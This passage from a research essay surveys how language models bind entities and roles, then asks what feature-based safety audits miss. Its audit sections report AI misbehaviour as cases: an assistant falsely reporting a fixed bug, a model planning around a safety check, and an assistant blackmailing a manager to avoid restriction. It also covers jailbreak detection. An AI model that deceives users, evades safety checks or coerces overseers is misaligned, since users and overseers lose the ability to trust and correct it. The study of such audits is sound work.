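An edit could also succeed if the code were atomic, with "polite as subject adjective" and "polite as object adjective" as unrelated vectors that the fitting procedure learned separately. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues ran the same test on the letter networks and GPT-OSS as on the states at full stops, leaving certain pairs out of the fitting. With n missing pairs, an atomic code again can't do better than 1/n!, the chance of correctly guessing where all the leftover items go. This limit may overstate how well an atomic code could do, because a real decoder might not know which items are left over.

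A fitted tensor product with enough dimensions can itself be atomic even if the network follows a rule, so McCoy and colleagues added a penalty that encourages the fit to use few dimensions. With five missing pairs, accuracy for three language models' states at full stops was 0% without the penalty and 86–90% with it. The limit for five pairs is under 1%.

A control experiment supports this reasoning. McCoy and colleagues built an encoder that gave each pair its own random vector, and trained a decoder to read the sums. The fitted code worked well on familiar pairs but failed completely on unfamiliar ones. When the encoder used a tensor product instead, the fitted code worked on both.

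For the letter networks, average accuracy was well above the limit in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, at least when more pairs were missing. For the states at full stops, accuracy was above the limit in every layer except the first, where the codes for some language models did no better than the limit. A decoder could still read simple sentences perfectly from that layer, so a state can record order in a layer that does not yet show clear evidence of a shared rule.

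For GPT-OSS, the codes with two missing pairs reached 94% on syllogisms and 100% on the Python and language tasks, where the limit is 50%. These figures come from the pairs used to choose the strength of the penalty, but the five tasks also did well on separate test pairs. Arithmetic was the exception at 43%, possibly because there are only ten digits and three were missing from each position, which left few examples of any rule. GPT-OSS may also store intermediate results, such as the product of two numbers, that a sum of separate numbers and roles can't easily describe. Either way, the arithmetic result doesn't support a shared rule, although edits of numbers worked very well.

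The results for the other tasks are strong evidence against a purely atomic code. They don't exclude a mixture, in which a model also has dedicated features for some common pairs, and they don't show that the model would handle a new word correctly in every role. McCoy and colleagues excluded the pairs from their fitting procedure, but GPT-OSS's training data may have included all of them. Training could have arranged the vectors for familiar pairs in a regular pattern without giving the model a way to extend that pattern. McCoy and colleagues mention earlier networks that were trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject and often made mistakes when it was an object. The invented word "flurg" would still be the better test of whether a model can apply the rule to a new word.

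### Binding by reference

A transformer can also bind items by giving their tokens matching identifiers, as in the earlier example of the red square and the blue circle. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) tested this idea with texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The model then had to name the city where one of them lives.

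They proposed that the activations at the four important words are

Alice + e₁, France + a₁, Bob + e₂, Thailand + a₂

The vectors e₁ and a₁ are binding identifiers for the first pair, and e₂ and a₂ for the second. The two identifiers in a pair don't have to be equal, as long as the model can match them. To answer a question about Alice, the model finds the attribute whose identifier matches hers.

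This account predicts what happens when the identifiers change but the words don't. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference a₂ − a₁ by averaging over 500 texts, then added it at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand". The activations should then be France + a₂ and Thailand + a₁, so Alice should match Thailand. They also swapped the people's identifiers, and then swapped the countries' and people's identifiers at once. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still gave the correct answer for the original text.

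| Edit | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% |
| swap the countries' identifiers | 0% | 3% |
| swap the people's identifiers | 0% | 1% |
| swap both | 97% | 99% |

The scores compare only the two countries in the text, so guessing would give about 50%. A score near 0% means the model consistently gave the other person's city. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. In the last row, the second swap restored the original matches, and the original answers came back. This is the most informative result, because an edit that merely damaged the activations would do more damage when applied twice.

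Feng and Steinhardt also changed the position information that attention uses, so that the two people's activations appeared to have swapped places. The answers barely changed, so the model was not just matching each name to the closest country.

The same identifiers work for very different content. In texts with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between the identifiers with differences estimated from another task. Accuracy was 80% with differences from texts about favourite foods and 71% with those from texts about coloured shapes, compared with 88% with those from the original task. When they removed the differences without replacing them, or replaced them with random ones, accuracy was about 30%, close to chance.

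Not every task works this way. In one multiple-choice task, the model had to connect a letter with the option "Positive" or "Negative". Feng and Steinhardt copied only the activations at the end of "Negative", including the space after it, from a text with the letters exchanged. This was almost enough to reverse the model's answers. The characters at those positions were the same in both texts, so the activations must have contained the letter as well as the option. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding.

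### Why can't a feature label state what an identifier means?

An SAE could learn a latent for a₁. Averages over hundreds of texts work as identifiers, so the direction must be fairly stable. This is better for the analyst than the case Wattenberg and Viégas worried about, in which Alice's identifier is a new vector in every text. But the passages where the latent is most active would include a country in one text, a food in another and a shape in a third, so the best available label would be something like "belongs to the first pair".

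That label could be accurate without showing where Alice lives. Knowing which identifier she has doesn't help either, because the model gives the same answers as before if Alice and France have the second identifier and Bob and Thailand the first, as the last row of the table shows. A match between two activations connects Alice with France, but a feature label describes only one of them.

To recover the facts, an analyst has to compare identifiers across tokens and know which ones match, so better labels for the individual latents wouldn't be enough.

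### Ordering codes and lookups

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, later found that these identifiers are closely related to order. They found a small number of directions that mainly encode whether an entity or attribute comes first, second and so on. Editing activations along these directions made the models connect an entity with a different attribute. This fits with the finding that apparent position hardly matters, because order can determine which identifier a word receives, and the model no longer needs the word's position once the word's activation contains that identifier.

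*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how attention can use such a code. The model stores one copy of the reference, called the address, in the same activation as the information to be retrieved, called the payload. A second copy, called the pointer, sits at the token where the model will use that information. When the pointer matches the address, attention copies the payload. In the example about Bob, the pointer at the end of the question would be "second pair", which would match the address at "Thailand", and the payload would be Thailand. The small transformer that answered questions about invented facts used a similar lookup, but its addresses contained the entity and the relation themselves.

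Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, found that the state at a model's last token held the pointer (a position) before it held the payload (a colour). They showed a model that processes pictures and text a row of three coloured squares and asked for the colour of one of them. Then they replaced the state at the last token with the state from a question about another picture. In the first twenty layers, this had no effect on the answer. In the next three, the model named the colour in the original picture at the position the other question asked about. After that, it named the colour at that position in the other picture.

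Position is less reliable in longer texts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found two other kinds of pointer by moving the last token's state between texts like these:

- Original: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- Source of the new state: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

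The answer that the model now gives for the original text depends on what the transferred state contains.

| Content of the transferred state | New answer |
|---|---|
| a pointer to the second pair | jam |
| a pointer to whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

With 20 pairs, position controlled the answer for the first and last pairs but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour for the middle pairs, where the other two pointers mattered more. Many of the remaining answers there came from pairs near the right one. The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A formula that combined all three pointers matched the models' predictions about 95% of the time.

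The model needs the pointer to the word itself because information flows only from earlier words to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" can't contain "tea", so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for an activation at a name that also contains "tea". An earlier step has to find Tim and pass on a pointer to him. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looked for these codes directly in the queries and keys that attention compares, and separated lookups by order from lookups by the word in the question.

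A label could name the content of a pointer to a word, but the label might mislead. For example, a latent labelled "Ann" at the end of the question could mean that the answer is Ann, or that the model is about to look up what Ann loves.

### A grid of entities and relations

A single identifier for each pair isn't enough when an entity has several attributes. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. Each city belongs in one cell of a grid:

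| | Relation 1: comes from | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, a linear method could read both numbers (2 and 2 for Berlin) from the activation at the city's name, using only two to five directions. When Dai and colleagues moved Berlin's activation around the plane of the two main directions, the model's score for Berlin was highest in Berlin's own cell and fell toward the edges. Disturbing the activations along these directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

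Interventions could also steer the model from one cell to another. Each question gave one city as an example and asked for the corresponding one, as in "Sean goes with Phoenix, so what does Jose go with?" Shifting the relation number at "Phoenix" from 1 to 2 should change the answer from Austin to Berlin. Such shifts lowered the score for the original answer and raised the score for the expected new one.

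The numbers are more than a count of words. When Dai and colleagues shuffled or removed some of the later attributes, a method fitted to the changed texts still predicted the original numbers well. Relations with similar meanings, such as hating and disliking a job, also had similar places in the grid, so the relation number partly reflects meaning, unlike a plain identifier.

The evidence that the grid has the same shape in every subject area is weaker. A method fitted to one area often failed in another until Dai and colleagues shifted the activations to line them up. Because they calculated a separate shift for each cell, they had to know each attribute's cell beforehand, and the shifts could have lined up even quite different arrangements.

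To use a grid reference, an analyst also has to know which entity each row stands for. "Row 2, column 2" at Berlin can be linked to Jose only if the analyst knows that row 2 is his. With that information, the code can be useful. In texts about a nurse and a CEO, reading the entity number at "female" identified the right person about 95% of the time, even when the text went against the stereotype.

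### How far do these experiments reach?

Most of this evidence comes from pairing people with countries, foods or boxes, which is easier than recording who did what to whom. People live in countries and not the reverse, so a model only has to match each person with the right country. In "Alice loves Bob", a shared identifier would show that Alice and Bob belong to the same event, but not who loves whom, so the model would also need to record their roles. Feng and Steinhardt's separate vectors for entities and attributes could do this in principle, but their texts never required it. McCoy and colleagues' edits do involve roles that the same words can fill, but the researchers specified those roles themselves and tested the edits in only one language model.

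The texts are also simple. Feng and Steinhardt mostly used two or three pairs in fixed sentences. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used up to 20 pairs, and their formula still worked with ordinary text between them, but no name or object appeared in more than one pair. Dai and colleagues had another language model rewrite their texts more naturally, but they found signs of the grid in real documents only when those documents resembled the texts used for fitting.

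Bindings also change in ordinary stories. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studies how a model updates them, but with lettered boxes, single-token objects, and only one swap. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that models tend to work out what is in a box when asked about it, instead of updating a record after every move. If so, the activations during the story may contain the moves but not yet their result, and an analyst might not find the box's current contents there even though the model will answer correctly.

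## How much of what a language model represents is relational?

GPT-OSS changed its answers as predicted when McCoy and colleagues moved an adjective from one noun to another, so at least one language model uses relational structure. The share of its representations that is relational depends on the unit of measurement. Who did what to whom can account for 6% of the information in a sentence and either 1% or 50% of the variation between activations, and still determine the answer to a question.

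### How many bits do roles and order take?

The simplest sentences that McCoy and colleagues used, such as "The spy helped the poet", combine two of 80 nouns with one of 16 verbs. Excluding sentences that repeat a noun, there are 80 × 79 × 16 = 101,120 possibilities, so specifying one takes 16.6 bits. Specifying the verb takes 4 bits, and specifying the two nouns, regardless of order, takes 11.6. The remaining bit, 6% of the total, specifies which noun is the agent.

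The same calculation works for lists of different words or letters in random order, including the five-word lists that McCoy and colleagues drew from 300 nouns.

| Input | Total bits | Bits for roles or order | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| two nouns from 80 and a verb from 16 | 16.6 | 1 | 6% |
| five words from 50,000 | 78.0 | 6.9 | 9% |
| five words from 300 | 41.1 | 6.9 | 17% |
| six letters from 26 | 27.3 | 9.5 | 35% |
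| all 26 letters | 88.4 | 88.4 | 100% |

In the last row, every list contains the same letters, so the lists differ only in the order of those letters. The share therefore depends heavily on the vocabulary and input length, which the researcher chooses.

These figures also assume that all combinations are equally likely. Roles need fewer bits when one assignment is more plausible, for example if dogs do 95% of the biting, but context also makes the words easier to predict, so the roles' share of the bits could go up or down. The percentages describe only the sentence, while the activation may also contain things the model has worked out, such as a guess about the next sentence.

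### Why does variance give a different answer?

Interpretability researchers often report how much of the variation between activations a description can predict. For the matrix code Ax + By, where x is the agent and y the patient, we can calculate how much a list of the nouns would predict. The code splits exactly into two parts:

Ax + By = ½(A + B)(x + y) + ½(A − B)(x − y)

Swapping the agent and patient leaves the first part unchanged and reverses the sign of the second. If both versions of each sentence are equally common, someone who knows only which two nouns occur can predict the first part but none of the second.

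Suppose A and B are random rotations of a large space and the nouns have random directions. The two parts then have about the same length, and the list of nouns explains half the variance. Now suppose instead that A = S + 0.1D and B = S − 0.1D, where S and D are also random rotations. The state becomes

S(x + y) + 0.1D(x − y)

The second part is now a tenth as long as the first, so it accounts for about 1% of the variance and the list of nouns explains the other 99%. Both codes still record the agent perfectly, and a later layer could multiply the small part by ten. Noise would be a bigger problem for the second code, but without noise, a description can explain 99% of the variance and still leave out who bit whom. Denning and colleagues found that reversing the roles changes a state less than switching to the passive does, which could reflect a code like this.

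Variance also depends on the scale of each entry in the activation. McCoy and colleagues note that some entries can dominate similarity measures even though they matter little to a model's behaviour. If one entry out of 1,000 has a standard deviation of 100 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1, that entry accounts for 91% of the variance. McCoy and colleagues divided every entry by its standard deviation before fitting their codes, which would reduce this entry's share to 0.1%. The division is reversible, so it changes the share of variance without adding or removing information.

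### What happens to the output without order?

Another way to measure relational content is to remove it and see how much worse the model performs. The drop in performance depends on what the model is asked. A model that kept only the words of "The spy helped the poet" could always detect whether the sentence mentions a poet, but it could only guess who got help.

If the task is to repeat the input exactly, every bit matters equally. Without the order of five words, the chance of getting the list right is one in 120, and without the identity of one of them, it is about one in 296. Most tasks need only some of the information, so a bit that determines the answer to one question can be irrelevant to another.

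Cui and colleagues also removed order in their experiments with rows of coloured squares. They replaced the model's vectors for each square with vectors for a square of the same colour alone in the middle of a picture, and the vectors for the background with those from an empty picture. This kept the colours but removed their arrangement, and performance fell substantially. But the task was to connect colours with positions, so we can't tell from this result how often the model needs order for other tasks.

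One could also count the tasks that need order. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) cites two older results that suggested few do. Shuffling the words of a text reduced BERT's performance less than researchers had expected. And BagNet, a network that processes small patches of an image and uses little information about how they fit together, was surprisingly good at recognising objects in photographs.

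These results show that a model could do well on the standard tests of the time without using much word order, but not that its states contained no information about it. Shuffling is also a weak test when the words have only one sensible arrangement, since a reader can guess that "postman the bit dog the" is about a dog biting a postman. Testing both versions of a role-reversed pair avoids this problem.

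A count of tasks also depends on who chooses them. All six tasks that McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS depend on structure, but a set of tasks that only involved identifying a text's topic might include none that do.

### Do networks keep order when they don't need it?

A bag of words fitted all four kinds of letter network at least reasonably well when McCoy and colleagues trained them to sort letters alphabetically, but it failed for networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists. The inputs were of the same kind in both cases, so the best explanation is that the networks learned to encode what their task required.

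For most of the sorting networks, however, two-sided roles such as "1 before, 2 after" still fitted better than a bag. McCoy and colleagues conclude that these networks kept some information about order. That may be right, but a two-sided role also specifies the length of the list, so the fitted code can use one vector for "Q in a list of four" and another for "Q in a list of six". If the network's own code for a letter varies with the list's length, two-sided roles will fit better than a bag even if the network does not represent order at all. Comparing a network's states for the same letters in several orders would show whether it does.

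The best fits for two of the four kinds used a letter's place in alphabetical order. M is "first" in the list Q, M, Z, V, R, and would still be first if those letters were rearranged. These roles are relational because they depend on how each letter compares with the others. But a network can compute them without information about the input's order, so relational content need not come from word order.

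Language models learn by predicting the next token, which sometimes depends on word order but often doesn't. We would therefore expect their representations to contain information about word order, but it may not account for much of the variance.

### What happened to the claim that CLIP is a bag of words?

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, turns images and captions into vectors using two separate networks. Training makes an image's vector more similar to the vector of its own caption than to those of other captions. Meeting this goal rarely requires binding. The words "orange", "square", "blue" and "triangle" are enough to find the right caption for a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, unless another caption describes a blue square and an orange triangle.

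Early studies, from 2022 and 2023, concluded that CLIP ignored such differences. On Winoground, a test with pairs of captions that use the same words in different orders, models like CLIP did only slightly better than chance. Researchers began to describe CLIP as a bag-of-words model.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, reproduced this result and then examined the image and caption vectors separately. They trained linear probes to identify a property of one object in a two-object scene, such as the colour of the cube, and tested them on combinations of object and property that had not appeared in training.

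| Scenes | Choosing the right caption over a swapped one | Probe on image vectors | Probe on caption vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple coloured shapes | 56% | 96% | 100% |
| animals | 50% | 95% | 100% |

CLIP's vectors appear to contain almost no binding if we judge by its choice of captions, but linear probes can recover nearly all of it. CLIP's image and text networks seem to record the binding in ways that don't match. Koishigarina and colleagues improved CLIP's choices considerably by applying a matrix to the caption vectors, without retraining either network.

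A suitable baseline for the probes' scores is about 50%, which a probe could reach by detecting which two properties were in the scene and guessing between them. Guessing among all eight properties would score 12%. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new networks only to detect which properties were present, a task that doesn't require binding. Probes on these networks still scored 66% for images and 85% for captions. Training on such a task therefore doesn't remove all binding information, and some of what the probes found in CLIP may be there simply because different inputs produce different vectors.

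The latest work explains why the image and caption networks disagree. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) approximated the vector for a two-object scene by adding a vector for each object, such as "red cube". The sum explained 90% of the variance for captions and 75% for pictures of animals. Using separate vectors for each object's position raised these figures to 92% and 84%.

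Each object's vector was in turn roughly the sum of vectors for its properties, such as "red" and "cube". If it were exactly that sum, swapping the colours of two objects would leave the scene's total unchanged. So the difference between a red cube with a blue sphere and a blue cube with a red sphere must lie in the part of the vectors that the sum of properties leaves out. Someone who measured only variance would treat that part, including CLIP's binding, as error in the fit.

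Uselis and colleagues also found that a simple network couldn't predict CLIP's object vectors from the objects' properties. CLIP thus seems to represent combinations of properties more as separate items than by a shared rule. Without such a rule, its image and caption networks are unlikely to produce matching vectors for a combination they haven't seen. The design does allow for a rule, since similar models trained from scratch on artificial scenes with enough different combinations learned to combine properties by multiplication and handled new combinations correctly.

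### Do current models get reversed roles right?

Newer models that process pictures and text can do much better than CLIP. *ROLECUE* tested eight of them on 192 pictures of one person doing something to another, such as pushing or carrying. One person wore red and the other blue, and the model had to say whether a sentence correctly described who was acting on whom. In half the sentences, the person being acted on came first, as in the German "Den Mann beißt der Hund" ("The dog bites the man").

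The table shows the results for German sentences of this kind, with the scores that two simple strategies would get.

| Model or strategy | Correct |
|---|---|
| ignoring the roles | 50% |
| always taking the first person mentioned as the agent | 0% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 18.8% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | at least 90% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | nearly 100% |

The two low scores are far below 50%, so these models are not treating the sentences as bags of words. They seem to rely too much on word order and overlook the grammar that marks the agent. Both also had trouble identifying the agent when given only the sentence.

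Qwen3-VL-8B failed differently. It identified the agent in 99% of the pictures, in every Japanese sentence that put the agent first, and in every Turkish sentence that put the patient first. But when it had to compare the picture with the sentence, it was right only 63% of the time for those Japanese sentences and 65% for the Turkish ones. As with CLIP, this task alone would suggest that the model doesn't represent the roles. A bias toward one answer, "yes" or "no", may explain part of the gap, since another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, scored near chance in several conditions by accepting almost every sentence.

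Models can also do well on text alone, as the three that Dawlah and colleagues questioned about active and passive sentences did.

### What about relations stored in the weights?

A model also knows facts that aren't in its input, such as that Miles Davis played the trumpet. Its weights store these facts, and its early layers add many of them to the activation at the subject's name. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one simple formula per relation could read them out:

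o ≈ Ws + b

Here, s is the activation at the subject's name in an earlier layer, and o is the final activation, from which the model predicts its answer. The matrix W and offset b are the same for every subject of a relation such as "plays the instrument". The researchers calculated them from eight examples by measuring how small changes in s affect o.

The tests covered 47 relations, mainly in the model GPT-J. For 48% of the relations, the formula predicted the same first token as the model for most subjects. It did badly on others, such as the CEO of a company, even though the tests included only facts that GPT-J got right. A model can therefore get facts about a relation right without encoding the relation in this linear form.

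The 48% is a share of relations, which can be very different from a share of facts. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with OLMo-3-7B. The formula matched the model's answer for 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. These two rates average 47.5%, but the data contain 24 countries and more than 900 people, so the formula matched the model's answer for fewer than 10% of the facts in the two relations combined.

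Later studies tried to explain these differences. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that the formula works better for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data. Rohweder and colleagues could predict its success without using the relation. They gave the model a neutral prompt such as "France is known for" and ranked possible next tokens with a linear readout of the activation at the subject's name. The higher the model's answers for a relation ranked, the better the formula worked for that relation, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. This suggests that the formula mostly reads out what the model already associates with a name.

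Some of its successes are also less impressive than they look. When Rohweder and colleagues asked a model which university each of 91 people had attended, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of them, so a formula could match many of these answers without distinguishing one university from another.

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, found that the formulas are not very specific. They fitted a formula to each relation and applied it to the subjects of the others. The formula for the gender associated with an occupation also worked about 65% of the time for the gender associated with a university degree. They conclude that the formulas mostly extract broad properties, such as a gender or a country, rather than particular relations. They also compressed all 47 matrices, which have 788 million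 entries, into a model with fewer than a million. On new examples from a larger set of 79 relations, the compressed formulas were right 42% of the time, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common answer.

Linear decoding is therefore weak evidence of binding. If the activation at "France" contains features for Paris, the euro and French, a list of them is enough to answer questions about France's capital, currency and language, because the list contains only one city, one currency and one language. The activation at "Turkey" might contain features for Ankara and Istanbul. A list of these doesn't specify which is the capital and which is the largest city, so the model has to record that in some other way.

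Some researchers also use "relation" much more broadly. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) counts the link between a sentence and its tense as a relation. A linear readout of the sentence's activation closely reproduced the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B gave to "past", "present" and "future", but was less accurate for Gemma-2-2B. By this definition, almost any question about a text concerns a relation, so nearly everything a model represents would be relational.

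None of these studies surveys everything a model represents. Christ and colleagues describe their 79 relations as a small and biased sample, and consider it infeasible for now to systematically map all the relations in a large language model.

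## What can a safety audit based on features miss?

Many questions a safety audit should answer are about roles. Deception involves a deceiver and a victim, and the auditor needs to know which of them the model is. If a document contains the sentence "Delete the old files", the model may treat it as an instruction from the user or only as text to summarise. A goal or belief represented in the activations could be the model's own, the user's or a fictional character's. A model that represents a break-in may be planning one or explaining to an administrator how one happened.

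It is especially hard to tell from a model's answers whose belief it represents. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks gives the example of a model that tells people what they already believe. Whenever they are right, its answers match those of a model that reports its own view.

Graders who read whole transcripts can make these distinctions. The grading rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) exclude a model that quotes, explains or rejects a deceptive plan without adopting it, or that considers deceiving someone but decides against it. A latent labelled "deception" might be active in all these cases.

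### One feature list for two conversations

Suppose an auditor's tool reports three latents, labelled "deception", "user" and "assistant", and all three are active in both of these conversations.

| Conversation | Deceiver | Intended victim |
|---|---|---|
| False report: the assistant failed to fix a bug and tells the user that it succeeded | assistant | user |
| False doctor: the user pretends to be a doctor, and the assistant notices | user | assistant |

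The auditor is looking for false reports. If the latents are equally strong in both conversations, an alarm based on them goes off for both or for neither, whatever its threshold. False alarms can then easily outnumber the real cases. If 100,000 conversations include 50 false reports and 2,000 false doctors, an alarm that catches every false report flags 2,050 conversations, and only 2.4% of those are false reports.

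An audit can also miss a lie that consists entirely of ordinary features. Suppose the assistant runs two sets of tests. The parser tests pass and the login tests fail, but the assistant tells the user the reverse. A true report would contain the same features: parser, login, passing and failing. If the activations at the test output link "login" with "failed", the assistant has contradicted something the model represents. A "deception" latent will reveal this only if the model also represents the report as deceptive.

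Steering can go wrong too. Suppose the model has a direction p for "the assistant is deceiving the user" and a direction q, at right angles to p, for "the user is deceiving the assistant". As with echo features, an SAE with too few latents might merge them into a single "deception" latent, (p + q)/√2. Subtracting two units of this latent lowers the activation along both p and q by about 1.4. That might make the assistant's report more honest but could also make the assistant more likely to believe the false doctor.

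These errors follow if the features leave out roles, but real audits can make the same errors for simpler reasons. A label may be wrong or too broad, or a probe may be weak or trained on the wrong distinction. To show that binding is the problem, researchers would need two cases in which the participants swap roles and the model's state changes, but the feature list stays the same.

### Is the model deceiving or reading about deception?

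Anthropic has used SAE features to check a model during training. It describes the method in the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Anthropic first used pairs of contrasting texts to find features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. It then sampled training transcripts and flagged those where a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. An automated system based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people reviewed the most worrying ones.

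Before that review, the system removed groups where the model was only reading about a concept, or writing fiction in which a character brought it up. These false alarms were common enough to need a separate step. The system identified them by reading the transcripts, so the information about roles that the features lacked came from the text.

These false alarms are mostly a problem of labels. A latent that responds to deception anywhere in a text may be working perfectly, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude from it alone that the model is deceiving someone. The full feature list might distinguish a model that is deceiving someone from one that is processing a text about deception, since it could also contain a latent for fiction or quoted text.

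A label can also suggest an attitude that the model may not have. In one episode, a safety check stopped Claude Mythos Preview from writing part of a script, and the model planned a way around the check. Features for secrecy and policy violations became active, although the text didn't mention either. Anthropic used a second model to describe the activations in words, and its descriptions suggested that Claude regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the circumvention, not a belief that it was wrong. That conclusion is uncertain because the second model can invent details.

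In another episode, a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active, and Anthropic took this to mean the model represented its action as wrong. This is plausible, since nobody else in the episode is an obvious candidate for the guilt, but that reasoning depends on the transcript because the label doesn't specify who is guilty or who thinks so.

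### Can features separate a request from a quotation?

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested something close to the question of whose instruction a model follows, by looking for harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B. Their harmless examples included harmful text inside an innocent request. One prompt asked how many words the text contained, and another listed the text among several instructions and told the model to ignore it. The final test used two new kinds of innocent request, which asked the model to repeat the text in capitals or to find synonyms for its key words. Its harmful prompts also included unfamiliar jailbreaks, additions meant to make a model comply with a harmful request.

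They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe on the activations scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. If it had ranked even 2% of the harmless prompts at random, it would have scored at most 0.99. So unless the quoted texts were very rare in the test, the probe separated almost all of them from the harmful prompts.

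Single SAE latents did much worse and couldn't even fit the training examples. Combinations of about 20 latents fit those examples and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The activations therefore contain the distinction, but a short list of latents doesn't capture it reliably. This isn't clear evidence of a binding failure, though. An innocent request adds words of its own, so latents for counting or capital letters could distinguish it without any information about roles. Most of the relevant information also remained in the SAE's full reconstruction, where a linear probe's AUROC on unfamiliar prompts was only 0.04–0.05 lower than on the original activations.

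Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned those concepts badly. The latents may also represent misleading cues just as well as useful ones. In an online discussion of the results, Marks argued that the experiment didn't test whether SAEs decompose activations well, because even a perfect decomposition might not help a small set of latents generalise. That is a fair objection to judging SAEs by this result, but an auditor who wants to detect harmful intent reliably still has good reason to prefer the probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also found no consistent improvement from adding SAE latents to other methods.

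A stricter test would keep the words the same. For example, a prompt could contain two texts, one harmful and one harmless, and the instruction "Count the words in the first text and do what the second one asks." Swapping the texts changes what the user wants without adding or removing any words. If a linear probe could separate the two versions and the SAE's latents couldn't, that would be good evidence that the latents don't encode which text has which role.

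### Whose emotion does a feature represent?

Anthropic's work on emotions comes closer to testing roles. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) calculated vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over stories about a character who felt it, then subtracted the average across all emotions.

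They also used dialogues between a user and an assistant whose emotions were chosen separately, such as an excited user and a melancholy assistant. This gave four vectors for each emotion, one for each combination of who felt it and whose turn the activations came from.

| Activations from | User's emotion | Assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| the user's turn | present speaker | other speaker |
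| the assistant's turn | other speaker | present speaker |

The two "present speaker" vectors for an emotion were very similar, and so were the two "other speaker" vectors. But the present-speaker vectors were nearly at right angles to the other-speaker vectors. The pattern held when Sofroniew and colleagues replaced the user and the assistant with two ordinary characters. So the model separates the present speaker's emotions from the other speaker's, but it doesn't seem to have special vectors for its own character.

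These pairs of directions look a lot like the echo features that Wattenberg and Viégas predicted. The emotions also had similar relations to each other in both sets of vectors, as they would if the model marked the role by applying the same matrix to each emotion's vector. But joy and excitement lead to similar text whoever feels them, so the model could instead have learned similar vectors for them separately in each role. The other-speaker vectors seem to include some of the present speaker's likely reaction.

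An auditor who reads a vector for the speaker's anger therefore also needs to know whose turn it is to tell who is angry. Chat software marks the turns, so the auditor can work this out from token position. The best place to read the assistant's emotion is the colon after "Assistant", just before its reply. Vector readings there correlated with those in the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

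When a text involves several people, knowing the turn in which a feature is active isn't enough to tell whom the feature is about. In one test, an assistant called Alex reads company emails and learns that Kyle, a manager who is about to restrict it, is having an affair. The "desperate" vector rose sharply when Alex read Kyle's plea to a colleague to keep the affair secret, and it was also high later, when Alex reasoned about its own situation and decided to blackmail Kyle. A simple alarm for desperation could go off at either point.

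Even in a turn with one speaker, an active emotion vector may not represent that speaker's emotion. When a user wrote that they felt great after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, the "terrified" vector was more active within the user's own message than when the dose was 1,000 milligrams. Sofroniew and colleagues think this reflects the model's assessment of the danger. They think the vectors generally represent whichever emotion matters for the text that comes next, rather than a lasting state of one person.

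The model can still connect emotions with people. The researchers wrote 16 texts in which one person felt one emotion and another person felt a different one, followed by a sentence that mentioned both people again. In later layers, each person's emotion became active again at their second mention, while the other person's stayed low. An unordered list of two people and two emotions couldn't produce this result, so the model must record who feels what.

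This is the best evidence so far that a feature-based audit can miss a binding that the model has. A reading of "desperate" doesn't show who is desperate, although the model can retrieve the right person's emotion. The evidence is incomplete because the researchers didn't swap the two people's emotions and compare complete feature lists. Their result suggests that an auditor could recover the binding by adding a sentence that mentions one person and reading the emotion there.

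### Can probes catch lies that look like honest answers?

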